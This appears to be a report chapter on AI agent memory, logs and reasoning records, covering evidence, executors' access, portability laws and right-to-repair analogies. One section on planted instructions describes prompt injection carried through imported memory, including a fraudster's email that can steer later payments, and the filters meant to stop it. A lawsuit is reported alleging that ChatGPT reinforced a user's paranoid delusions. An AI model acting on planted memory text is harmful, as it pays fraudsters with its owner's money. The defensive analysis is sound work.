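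Editable memory would let the bookkeeper remove the fraudster's account number, but it wouldn't show her which payments had relied on it. A step-by-step display of the agent's plans and actions, also on the list, would help, though Feng and colleagues warn that too much detail could overwhelm people. They leave open who should correct an entry about somebody else, such as the baker, and whether the system should keep the old version after an edit.

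### Reasoning that the owner cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Some developers don't show customers this text, which might explain why the agent trusted the email. OpenAI and Anthropic have returned a summary and given the customer's software the full reasoning only in encrypted form, like the text that Codex carries from one request to the next.

OpenAI explained its decision to hide the raw reasoning from users in September 2024, when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, which required letting the model reason freely. OpenAI therefore did not train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users the unfiltered text. It also cited competitive advantage. A rival could use a strong model's full reasoning to train its own model. Anthropic has said that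 its summaries of model reasoning help to prevent misuse.

These are decent reasons not to show everyone the raw text. They are weaker when a customer has lost money and wants to read the reasoning behind one payment. Letting an examiner read it afterwards, under a duty of confidentiality, would give competitors very little and needn't affect how OpenAI trains its models.

In the bookkeeper's case, the model may have noticed that the account number had changed and dismissed the change, or it may never have compared the two numbers. Or the email may have contained a hidden instruction that the model followed. Each explanation calls for a different fix and might affect who should bear the loss. A summary could omit the one sentence that would show which explanation is right, and only the developer, whom the bookkeeper may want to blame, can read what the summary leaves out.

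She loses less than it first appears, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Feng and colleagues give the same warning about interfaces that display an agent's reasoning. If the text read "the supplier has confirmed the change", it would be a useful clue to why the agent paid, but not proof. The prompt and the action log are better evidence, and she can keep both.

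She should still keep the encrypted text. A court could in principle order OpenAI to decrypt it later, if the key still exists. Under zero data retention, hers may be the only copy. With a downloadable model that reasons in text, she could read the reasoning herself.

### Correcting errors without destroying evidence

Once the bookkeeper knows what went wrong, she has to correct the memory entry that contains the fraudster's account number. Otherwise the harness may load it again and the agent may pay the fraudster a second time. The action log accurately shows that €4,000 was paid to the fraudster's account. If she replaced that account number with the printer's real one, the log would be false, and the bank and the police would lose evidence of where the money went.

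Memory affects what the agent does next, so errors in it should be easy to fix. People rely on an action log to find out what happened, so nobody should be able to rewrite it, including the owner and the developer, and least of all anyone who would benefit. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that The New York Times and other news organisations have asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, which they accuse of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs. Whether or not the accusation is true, a party that has the only copy of the logs will find it hard to disprove.

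A log can also be wrong. The harness might record a payment as complete, only for the bank to reject it later. She should then add a dated note with the correction and her name, and leave the original entry in place. Bookkeepers likewise correct a mistake in a ledger by posting a second entry that reverses it. The GDPR's right to correction similarly lets people have incomplete data completed with a supplementary statement.

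Some log entries accurately record the agent's reasoning but include a false claim about a person. For example, a log might show that the agent refused a baker credit because he "pays late", when he has always paid on time. The baker should be able to have the claim removed from the agent's memory and a note added to the log so that later readers don't take the claim as fact.

Editing memory can also destroy evidence. The false account number helps explain the payment, and if she overwrites it, she may be unable to show that the agent ever had it. The harness could keep old versions where the agent doesn't load them. But if her assistant asks her to remove the note about his hospital appointment, he won't want a copy archived. A reasonable compromise would be to keep an old version only if the agent relied on it for something a person might dispute, such as a payment or a refusal of credit,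 and only while a dispute is still likely. This requires a record of which entries influenced which actions.

| Record | Treatment | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory about the user | The user can edit it | Errors affect later behaviour |
| Memory about other people | The deployer edits it, and acts on justified requests from the people described | They can be harmed by it but can't safely have access to the whole file |
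| Conversation history | Annotation only | An edit would change what someone said |
| Action log | Annotation only | It is evidence of what happened |
| Stored reasoning | Annotation only, even when encrypted | A changed copy is useless in an investigation |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Annotation only, including the user's objection to a mistaken flag | Both the flag and the objection may matter later |

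A rule that records may be annotated but not rewritten doesn't require anyone to keep them forever. A user can still rephrase an earlier message to get a better answer, as long as the original remains in the history.

### A dead user's chats

Deciding who should have access to the records is harder when the user has died. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, and two lawsuits allege that it reinforced his belief that people close to him were plotting against him.

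First County Bank, the executor of Soelberg's mother's estate, sued OpenAI in a California state court that December. The suit alleges that OpenAI is refusing to give the estate the full chat logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). The complaint cites conversations that had appeared on social media. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the bank, expects the logs to document in detail how AI has helped target people, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. Later that month, Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's own estate, brought a separate case in federal court.

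Both sets of claims have survived so far. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Lyons's case or pause it in favour of the state proceedings. In November 2026 Hagens Berman, the law firm acting for Soelberg's estate, still listed the case as active, with the April order as the latest step. That order didn't address who should get the chats, and there is no reported ruling on this in either case.

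The two estates have different claims to Soelberg's chats. He could have exported them while he was alive, so Lyons can argue that this power passed to her with the rest of his affairs. His mother's estate can't argue that, because the account wasn't hers, but it needs the chats as evidence about her death.

The main argument against both is privacy. People tell chatbots things they hide from their families, and may expect those things to stay hidden. Most US states, including Connecticut, have adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act. In general, it gives an executor the content of a dead person's electronic communications only if that person had consented or a court orders it. Executors can obtain other digital files more easily. It isn't clear which rule covers chatbot conversations. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026)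 argues that the federal Stored Communications Act protects both prompts and responses, so the authorities need a warrant to get them. If courts also treat chats as communications under the law on digital assets, the classification that protects living users from the police will also make chats harder for executors to obtain.

The rules OpenAI (2026) published in April for civil requests don't mention executors or dead users. They direct users to the company's ordinary tools to get their own data, and anyone else to a subpoena or court order. OpenAI promises to notify the user before disclosing anything, where possible and appropriate, but a dead user can't object.

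When the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted his chats selectively, argued that the court needed "the full picture", and submitted the transcripts under seal. The objection was fair, and it also supports disclosure in the Soelberg and Adams cases, because if OpenAI alone has the complete chats, the estates can't tell whether it is quoting selectively.

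Judges have ordered disclosure in other cases. In April 2026, one gave OpenAI until the 17th to provide a living man's chat logs to lawyers for a former girlfriend who feared for her safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman had sued eight days before that deadline. On 3 December, another judge refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge school shooter's chats secret. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument based on the Stored Communications Act and set the chats' publication for 8 December, with narrow redactions, according to Faisal (2026), *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*.

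For Soelberg's chats, disclosure to the lawyers is the better model. Both estates need the complete record to argue their cases, but relatives and the public don't need to read all of his private conversations. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's memory features deepened his psychosis. To test this, the lawyers would also need to see what ChatGPT had stored about him and what it retrieved for particular answers, if OpenAI still has those records.

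Users could settle part of this in advance by naming someone who may read their records after they die, or by refusing access to everyone. Such a refusal should keep out curious relatives, but it shouldn't stop a court from examining the chats when someone else has been killed.

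## Moving memory to another provider

Portability is the ability to take records out of one service and use them in another. The bookkeeper can change the model behind her harness without moving anything, because her memory file stays on her laptop. If she had kept her clients' details in ChatGPT, she would first have to get them off OpenAI's servers.

How much a copy of her memory would help a user depends on its form. A file she can download and read is enough for a backup, or to show what an assistant told her. To switch assistants without starting again, she needs a file that the new service can turn into working memory. A continuous connection that sends updates from the old service to the new one is useful mainly if she wants to keep using both.

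### Asking the old assistant what it knows

Claude's import tool needs no help from the old provider. The user asks the old assistant to write down what it knows, then pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the process:

1. The user copies a ready-made prompt into a chat with the old assistant. The prompt requests every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned about her, with dates if available and in her own words where possible. She can change the prompt to leave out sensitive subjects.
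2. The old assistant writes the list as a single block of text, then states whether the list is complete.
3. She pastes the list into a box in Claude's settings.
4. Claude extracts the main points and stores them as separate entries, which she can review and change.

Anthropic calls memory imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. A user leaving Claude can copy their memory entries from the settings page or ask Claude to write them out word for word.

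Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same copy-and-paste method for Gemini, and a second method that transfers whole conversations. The user requests an export of her conversations from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the ZIP file (up to 5 GB) to Gemini. The process may take a day, after which she can continue her old chats there. If she later uploads a newer export, Gemini adds the new conversations and overwrites the earlier copies. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. In April 2026 the tool worked only with adults' personal accounts, and Google did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

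Exporting data from ChatGPT is easier than importing it. OpenAI sends users a ZIP file within about seven days, with their conversations in JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. A user can upload exported conversations to a new ChatGPT chat, but OpenAI says ChatGPT can then refer to them only in that chat. The upload doesn't restore memories or custom instructions, even between two ChatGPT accounts, though the user could paste in a list of memories and ask ChatGPT to remember it. In ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, OpenAI lets administrators decide whether members may export their data.

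The pasted list works without a shared file format because the models at both ends can read ordinary text. But the old assistant can list only what its harness loads into the prompt or lets it search. If it says the list is complete, that statement is also model output and could be wrong. A careful user would compare the list with the memory page in her settings. ChatGPT users can also check it against the memory updates in their export.

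Even a complete list has at most a date for each entry. It doesn't link to the message an entry came from or distinguish what the user said from what the assistant guessed. If the assistant had guessed that "the bakery pays late", Claude would receive that as though the bookkeeper had stated it. Two models would also have chosen what to keep, the one that wrote the list and the one that extracted its main points.

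### What survives when another model reads the memory

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measured what happens when one model works from another's notes. The study used two small downloadable models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from its training. Each model turned the histories into memory, then answered questions using its own memory and the other model's.

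The researchers compared free-form notes, where the model decides what to write, with fixed records, where every fact must fit a form such as "project A, deadline, Friday". The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Memory format | Model answering | From its own memory | From the other model's memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
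| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Their measure of what survives is

retained performance = (accuracy with inherited memory − chance) / (accuracy with own memory − chance)

where chance is practically zero here. Qwen kept about 72% of its performance when it had to use Llama's notes, while Llama reached about 126% of its own with Qwen's. Goyal and Ray had predicted an average loss of more than five points for notes. They didn't find one, because the two directions cancelled out.

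In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 65%. Rewriting the notes in the new reader's style recovered nothing, though the researchers only partly completed that test. The problem was therefore mostly missing facts, and much less unfamiliar phrasing. Fixed records did very well, but Goyal and Ray had built the form from the same fields they used to generate the histories, and a bookkeeper's habits won't fit a form so neatly.

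With the full original history in the prompt, Llama answered 71% of the questions correctly and Qwen 91%, far better than either did from notes. Attempts to improve inherited notes without the history never reached 90% of the score the new model achieved with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it always reached its output limit before finishing. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones would probably write better notes, but no model can recover a fact from notes that omit it. Anyone who switches providers should therefore take the conversation history along with the memory, and request it before closing the account.

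Moving can also break search. Software matches text by meaning using numbers called embeddings, and embeddings from different models aren't comparable. Goyal and Ray found that upgrading the embedding model for a whole index raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while converting only half of it raised accuracy by 5.0 points and produced no error message. If the bookkeeper replaces OpenAI's search service with a local one, she should rebuild her entire index.

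### Portable Agent Memory and other shared formats

Several proposals from 2026 would replace the pasted list with a standard file. *memorywire* (2026) criticizes memory frameworks for each defining their own records and their own rules for creating and deleting them. In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) object that users can neither move their memory between vendors nor prove that a vendor has deleted it. Minh's Internet-Draft, *Memory Interchange Bundle Format for AI Agents* (2026), specifies a JSON file. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit to the internet's standards process, and this one expires on 16 December 2026 unless renewed. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would move the agent's code as well as its memory.

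*Portable Agent Memory* (Ravindran, 2026) describes a protocol and provides working software for it. The protocol sorts memory into events, facts, skills, unfinished work, and identity, which includes preferences and policies. The software computes each entry's ID from its content, so changing the content changes the ID. Each entry also lists the IDs of the entries it came from. For example, "The bakery pays late" would list the IDs of the emails behind it, and if someone altered one of those emails, its ID would no longer match the one listed. The operator, here the bookkeeper, signs the whole file. She can also issue tokens that limit what another agent may do, such as letting it read facts but not pass them on.

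On import, the receiving software verifies the IDs and the signature, removes entries that the token doesn't cover, and scores the others:

relevance = 0.2 × recency + 0.3 × salience + 0.4 × similarity + 0.1 × depth

Salience is how important the entry is, similarity is how closely it matches the current task, and depth favours original entries over those derived from them. The software includes in full any entry that scores at least 0.7, summarises those between 0.3 and 0.7, and drops the rest, noting how many it dropped. Suppose an old email about the bakery's payment terms gets 0.1 for recency, 0.5 for salience, 0.9 for similarity and 1 for depth. Its combined score is 0.63, so the new agent would see only a summary of the terms, even though it needs them to write a payment reminder.

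In a pilot with 50 tasks, Ravindran moved memory between versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini that are now about two years old. The receiving agents succeeded 84% to 88% as often as the original agent, compared with 35% for agents without memory. The pilot didn't include agents that received a pasted list, so the protocol may have little advantage over copying and pasting.

The protocol could cause two problems for the baker. An exported entry has to come with every entry it was derived from to keep its origin verifiable, so sharing one line about him could mean sharing his emails too. Authorised parties can also still recover redacted content, so redacting the baker's name wouldn't erase it, though Ravindran considers this kind of redaction compatible with a person's right to erasure.

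### Planted instructions

Agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, some of which contain text meant to influence them. If the old agent saved such text in its memory, an import copies it to the new one. The text is then harder to recognise because its source is lost and all the imported memories seem to come from the user. A fraudster's email from March could therefore affect a payment the new agent makes in December, even though the fraudster never dealt with the new provider.

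Portable Agent Memory puts imported entries between markers that label them as data, with a notice that the model should not follow instructions inside them. It also disables phrases that attackers commonly use and removes content that doesn't match its declared type. In Ravindran's test of 200 attacks, the phrase filters stopped 197 and the content-type check stopped the other three. But the test used known attack patterns that the filters were written to recognise, so it gives little idea of how well the defence would work against an attacker who had studied it.

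The bookkeeper's fraud would be harder to stop, because the planted text needn't contain an instruction. "The printer's account number has changed" is the kind of ordinary fact she wants her agent to remember, and the agent would act on it without being told to. A signature wouldn't help either, because it shows only that nobody has altered the entry since she signed it. *MutMem-V2* (2026), which proposes signed records of who authorised each change to a memory, states this limit: "Cryptographic integrity does not imply that remembered content is true."

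*memorywire* would have a person see and approve each change before the software stores it. That could work for a chatbot user with a few dozen entries, but few people would carefully read thousands. A more practical rule is to import facts but not permissions, so that the bookkeeper has to set the new agent's spending limits herself. For the few facts that can cost her money, such as account numbers, the new agent should ask her to confirm each one with the supplier before its first payment.

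### A memory store outside the assistants

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) proposes that, instead of repeatedly transferring memory between providers, each person keep one memory store from which every assistant has to request information. It reports on the Global Memory Workshop, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI held in March 2026 with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division.

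Suppose the bookkeeper asks an assistant to write a reminder to the baker. The assistant sends the store a request with a token that shows what the assistant may see. An authorisation service checks the token, and a "context router" then selects only the information the task requires, such as the baker's payment terms, and leaves out her other clients. A log records the request. The assistant submits anything new it learns as a proposed entry with its source, and the store keeps what she stated separate from what a model inferred. To change assistants, she would cancel one token and issue another.

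This would remove most of the work of switching, but cancelling a token only stops future requests. The old assistant's provider may still have data it already received. The report calls for trust to rest on rules that the system can enforce, but the system can't enforce anything on another company's servers. Someone also has to run the store, and if a large AI company does, the bookkeeper is locked in again, this time to that company's store. Stanford HAI would like the software that manages the store to run on people's own devices, but acknowledges that most current systems send personal information to hosted models for summarising and filtering. Earlier attempts at personal data stores struggled partly because people had to host them themselves. The design is still untested, and the participants recommend open standards and pilot projects in education, health and workforce services.

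### What the law requires

Article 20 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, lets people receive the personal data they have "provided" to a controller in a structured, machine-readable format and send it to another controller. This right covers data that the controller processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The controller must send the data directly to the new service if that is technically feasible.

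In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection regulators interpret "provided" broadly. The term covers what a person types in and what a service observes about her as she uses it, such as her search history. It doesn't cover what the company infers from that data, such as a credit score.

Memory doesn't fit these categories well, because one entry can contain all of them. If the bookkeeper tells ChatGPT when she bills clients and it stores "sends invoices on the first of the month", the entry rephrases data she provided, and Article 20 arguably covers it. Article 20 probably doesn't cover a guess that she is anxious about money. Most of the memories that Dash and colleagues examined only restated what the user had written, so Article 20 may leave out less than this example suggests. The GDPR's right of access also covers inferences. It doesn't require a format that other software can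 import, but this matters less now that an assistant can read any list a user pastes in.

Article 20 of the GDPR does little for the bookkeeper's business. The right to data portability belongs to the person the data describes, so the bookkeeper can't use it to move the baker's data. It also applies only against data controllers, and with a business account the controller is usually the business itself rather than the provider.

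The EU's Data Act may help the bookkeeper more. Since 12 September 2025 it has required providers of "data processing services", which include cloud storage and much cloud software, to let customers switch. Providers can require up to two months' notice and then normally have 30 days to complete the move. They can charge no more than their costs for the switch, and from 12 January 2027 it must be free. They must hand over data including the inputs and outputs generated by the customer's use of the service, except for trade secrets and material protected by intellectual property rights. Memory that an agent wrote about the bookkeeper's clients looks like output, so the Data Act may cover inferences that Article 20 doesn't. A paid assistant on a provider's servers plausibly counts as a data processing service, but the Act's definition was written with cloud computing in mind and doesn't mention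 AI assistants.

The Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) has been in force since 1 July 2026, and an amended version replaces it in July 2027. Both versions apply only to social media services, which the Act defines as public sites where account holders have profiles, connect with each other and post content. A private conversation with an assistant does not fit that definition. The enacted text has no rule on transfers between AI models, although *AB 2169* (2026), an analysis of a similar bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Utah's law as covering them. Utah's law also lets companies withhold inferences about users.

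California's bill would have gone further by requiring companies that offer AI models to hand over "contextual data" within five business days, including conversations, files, preferences and the model's inferences, but not trade secrets. Where feasible, they would also have had to provide a continuous connection to other AI models. According to CalMatters' *AB 2169* (2026), a committee held the bill on 14 May 2026, and it has not moved since. The Kentucky General Assembly's bill *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026) defines contextual data in nearly the same words but omits inferences.

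### The case for a right to portable memory

The usual argument goes like this:

1. An assistant that remembers someone is more useful to them than one that doesn't, so leaving it is costly.
2. If leaving is costly, the provider can raise prices or let quality slip without losing many users, and new companies find it harder to compete.
3. The memory exists largely because of what the user wrote and corrected.
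4. Providers benefit from keeping users, so they won't make memory portable unless the law requires it.
5. So the law should give users a right to take their memory with them.

Leaving a provider is much harder for some users than for others. Someone with a few dozen ChatGPT memories could paste them into another assistant in a minute. An agent that has handled a firm's accounts for a year is much harder to replace. It may have learned hundreds of exceptions that nobody wrote down, and its owner may discover a missing one only when the new agent makes a mistake.

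People may leave a provider over its conduct as well as its price or quality. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* mentions people who have "soured on OpenAI" over its deal with the US Department of Defense. Users who object to a company's conduct can do little except switch, and portability makes switching easier. But it may have a long-run drawback, since in Chen and colleagues' economic model wider portability can reduce the amount of good memory that people and platforms produce.

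The user's contribution justifies giving her a copy, and portability requires no more than that.

Anthropic and Google built import tools without a law requiring it, because these tools bring in customers. Neither has the same reason to make leaving easy. The pasted list also has to come from the old assistant, which its provider could train to refuse. A law should therefore concentrate on exports and leave imports to competition. Utah's amended act takes this approach, as it doesn't require any company to receive data.

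**Other people's data moves too.** ChatGPT's memory can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, so a transfer may include data about people who only emailed the user. Under Article 20, a transfer must not harm the rights of others. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) will require other users' consent before their data moves as part of someone else's network of contacts. That works when everyone has an account on the same site, but the bookkeeper can't ask everyone who has ever emailed her. The 2017 guidelines handle this better by letting her move the data but allowing the new provider to use it only for her purposes. Training a model on the baker's emails would break that rule, so a company that trains on imported chats should at least leave out what other people wrote.

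Exporting an agent's inferences could reveal the developer's methods if the export includes hidden scores, search indexes or the code that decides what to store. This concern is much weaker for memory in plain text. An entry such as "The bakery pays late" reveals almost nothing about how a model works, and it is hardly secret if users can already see it on a settings page. A right to export whatever the user can already read would avoid most of the conflict between export and secrecy. Providers might respond by showing users less, so the law would also need to protect the right to read stored memory.

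**Memory shaped for one model may mislead another.** A note such as "always check the dates twice" may correct a fault that the new model doesn't have. But missing facts did more damage in Goyal and Ray's experiment, so the right to move memory should also cover the conversation history. The new assistant can then write its own notes from it.

**New connections create new ways to steal data.** Technology associations told California's legislators that a public interface for extracting user data would attract hackers, and that nobody has proved open protocols secure at this scale. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested removing AI models from the bill because it was unclear how the models could work together. Both points apply mainly to continuous connections, which must stay open to many companies at once. Claude and Gemini already accept one-off transfers.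 A right to a complete file within a few days would bring most of the benefit, and lawmakers could add continuous connections once someone has shown how to secure them.

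## The comparison with tractors, cars and the right to repair

Disputes over the repair of machines such as tractors are older than disputes over AI agents, and owners have won some rights in them that users of agents might also want. A farmer whose tractor stops in the middle of harvest can't change manufacturers that afternoon. He has to find out what is wrong with it, and until recently he often needed the manufacturer's software to do so. A user who dislikes her AI provider can move her agent's memory to another provider, if she can export it.

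The right to repair is the ability of a product's owner to fix it, or hire anyone to fix it, without depending on the manufacturer. It used to be mostly about access to spare parts and manuals. In a modern tractor, though, sensors detect a fault and software stores a code that identifies it. An owner who can't read the code may not know which part to replace, and may need more software to make the new part work. The argument about repair is therefore now partly about who can read the machine's records.

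### John Deere

For decades the American farm equipment maker Deere let only its authorised dealers make repairs, according to a New York Times report quoted in Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026). The National Agricultural Law Center (2026) describes a narrower restriction, in which farmers could still do some mechanical work but only dealers had the fully functional version of Deere's repair software. Dealers could also use the software to search known faults and solutions and to send problems to Deere's engineers.

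Deere has given safety and secrecy as its main reasons for limiting owners' access to its repair software. In a 2023 agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, a farmers' lobby group, Deere promised owners better access but kept the right to withhold anything that would let them disable safety features or emissions controls, change an engine's power or learn trade secrets. The worry about emissions is reasonable, since some owners do disable the controls. But it only justifies restricting reprogramming, because reading a fault code doesn't change how an engine runs. Secrecy is also a fairly weak reason when mechanics at every authorised dealer already use the software. Dealers also earned money from the repairs that owners couldn't do themselves.

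In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere, alleging that it had monopolised the repair of its own machines by reserving the tools for its dealers. Three more states joined a month later. Deere agreed to settle on 8 July 2026. For ten years it must give farmers and independent repairers the same repair resources as its dealers, including new resources once more than half of its dealers have access to them, according to Insurance Journal's *Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (2026). It will also pay $1 million.

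Deere can charge for the resources, but only on "fair and reasonable" terms, which depend among other things on what dealers pay and what owners can afford. According to the National Agricultural Law Center, the resources include manuals, the collection of known solutions and the ability to reinstall a machine's software. Deere keeps its intellectual property and can require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent, but its dealers may not retaliate against owners who go elsewhere. Some items are not due until the end of 2026, including diagnosis without an internet connection, which owners need in fields with no signal.

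The settlement needed a judge's approval to take effect, and the FTC still listed the case as pending at the end of July. Farmers had also brought a class action in 2022, which Deere agreed to settle for $99 million, as Equipment World reported. That agreement contained no finding of wrongdoing, according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026). So the allegations remain unproven, and neither case is a precedent about who owns a tractor's data. The FTC based its case on competition, and under the settlement owners can see and do whatever a dealer can when repairing a tractor.

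### Event data recorders in cars

Most cars sold in the United States contain an event data recorder, a small computer that stores readings such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. It usually sits under the carpet beneath the driver's seat, according to Harper (2020), in *Automobile Data Recorders and the Future of the Fourth Amendment*. In the Driver Privacy Act, the U.S. Congress (2015) made the data in these recorders the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee in the case of a leased car. Nobody else may access it unless:

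- a court or another authority with jurisdiction authorises it;
- the owner or lessee consents, which can include agreeing to a subscription that describes how the company will retrieve and use the data;
- federal officials need it for a safety investigation and don't disclose whose car it was;
- someone needs it to arrange or assess the need for emergency medical help after a crash;
- researchers need it to study traffic safety, again without disclosing whose car it was.

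The Act is one of the few laws that call data "property", but it gives owners less control than the word suggests. The exception for subscriptions is probably the widest in practice, because a buyer who accepts the terms of a car's online services may have given the manufacturer access without noticing. The Act also sets no penalty of its own for breaking the rule. But it has no exception for monitoring safety across all of a manufacturer's cars, so a manufacturer that wants to do this needs the owner's consent or another exception.

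Data is of little use to an owner who can't read it, so a separate federal regulation requires carmakers to ensure that tools for reading the recorders are commercially available, as Nelson Law's *Who Owns Your Black Box Data?* explains. Congress also ordered a study of how many seconds a recorder should capture, followed by a rule, since an owner can't learn anything from readings the device never stored. For an agent, the equivalent would be a minimum standard for what its action log contains.

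The property rule also leaves some questions about police access unsettled. Harper found state courts divided on whether downloading a recorder's data counts as a search under the US Constitution, which would normally require a warrant. The Act gives owners property only in the data the recorder itself retains, but newer cars have other computers that store far more and send some of it to the manufacturer.

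### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It struck a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

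Within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed its camera video and other sensor data into a single file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla (Electrek, 2025). Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as was standard for Teslas. Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon wanted the snapshot for their lawsuit against Tesla and began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla told them it didn't have the file.

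The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the plaintiffs recovered the file. Tesla said it had searched its servers for two ID numbers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. The Florida Highway Patrol still had the computer, and the plaintiffs obtained it in August 2024. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the file had been on its servers from the start.

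Thadani and Siddiqui add in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly found the file within minutes, working from a copy of the computer's contents. He had strongly opposed Tesla's suggestion to switch the computer on first to see what it held. Switching it on can start software updates, which might have overwritten a file already marked for deletion.

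The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. One of its engineers testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was not enough evidence of intent. She refused to punish Tesla by deciding the case against it, partly because the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial, but ordered it to pay what they had spent on recovering the data.

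In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. At trial, the plaintiffs showed a video made from the recovered data, in which the car's software detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. They argued that the car should have warned McGee. At 62 mph, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds. Tesla argued that the same video proved McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road.

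It is hard to know how much the file's absence, as opposed to its contents, influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla asked for a new trial, calling the evidence about lost data "highly prejudicial but irrelevant". Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief in July supporting Tesla's position, lists the appeal as pending.

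The Driver Privacy Act would not have given the plaintiffs the snapshot, because they didn't own the car and the file was outside the event data recorder. They got it because the car hadn't fully erased its copy and the police had kept the computer. They also needed an unusual expert, Greentheonly, to recover it. He says he couldn't do the same with a Tesla that crashed today, because the company has tightened access to crash data.

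A bookkeeper whose agent runs on her laptop can deliberately collect the kind of evidence the plaintiffs got by luck. Besides keeping the action log, her harness can record when it sent each prompt and whether the developer's server replied. If the developer later denies receiving a prompt, she can use this record to show that it did. After a bad payment, she should copy the memory file before restarting the agent, because background processes like OpenClaw's may rewrite it.

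### The EU Data Act

Besides its rules on switching cloud providers, the European Union's Data Act gives users rights over data from connected products, such as tractors, cars and household appliances. These products collect data about their use or surroundings and can communicate it. A user can be someone who owns, rents or leases the product, or who receives a digital service tied to it.

On request, the company that holds the data must give it to the user without undue delay and free of charge, in a machine-readable format and at the same quality that the company has. It must provide the data continuously where feasible. The user can also tell the company to send the data to someone else, including an independent mechanic who competes with the manufacturer's dealers. The largest platforms, which the EU has designated as "gatekeepers", can't receive data this way. Companies can use non-personal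 data from the product only under a contract with the user.

Under the Act, a manufacturer that claims a trade secret has to identify the secret data and agree with the user on ways to keep them confidential. If they can't agree, or if the user breaks the agreement, the manufacturer can withhold those data. Otherwise it can refuse only in exceptional cases, where it can show that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage despite such measures. In either case it has to give written reasons and notify a regulator, and the user can challenge the decision.

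The manufacturer and the user can agree by contract to restrict access to data if access could undermine legal security requirements and seriously harm people's health, safety or security. A general worry that someone might misuse the data doesn't meet this condition.

Other limits come from the definitions. The Act covers raw data and data processed just enough to be usable, but not what a company infers from them with complex proprietary software. Products from small manufacturers are exempt, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out. The Act also covers only data that the manufacturer designed to be retrievable, which gives manufacturers an incentive to make less data retrievable. If the data stay on the device and the manufacturer has no access, there may be nobody to send a request to, according to JD Supra's *Your Data Act queries answered*.

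### Could the Data Act cover an agent?

The Act defines a "virtual assistant" as software that processes demands, tasks or questions and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected products. This definition fits agents quite well. But EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68* shows that the rules cover a virtual assistant only insofar as it interacts with a connected product or a related service, so they don't cover records of anything else it does.

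| Arrangement | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
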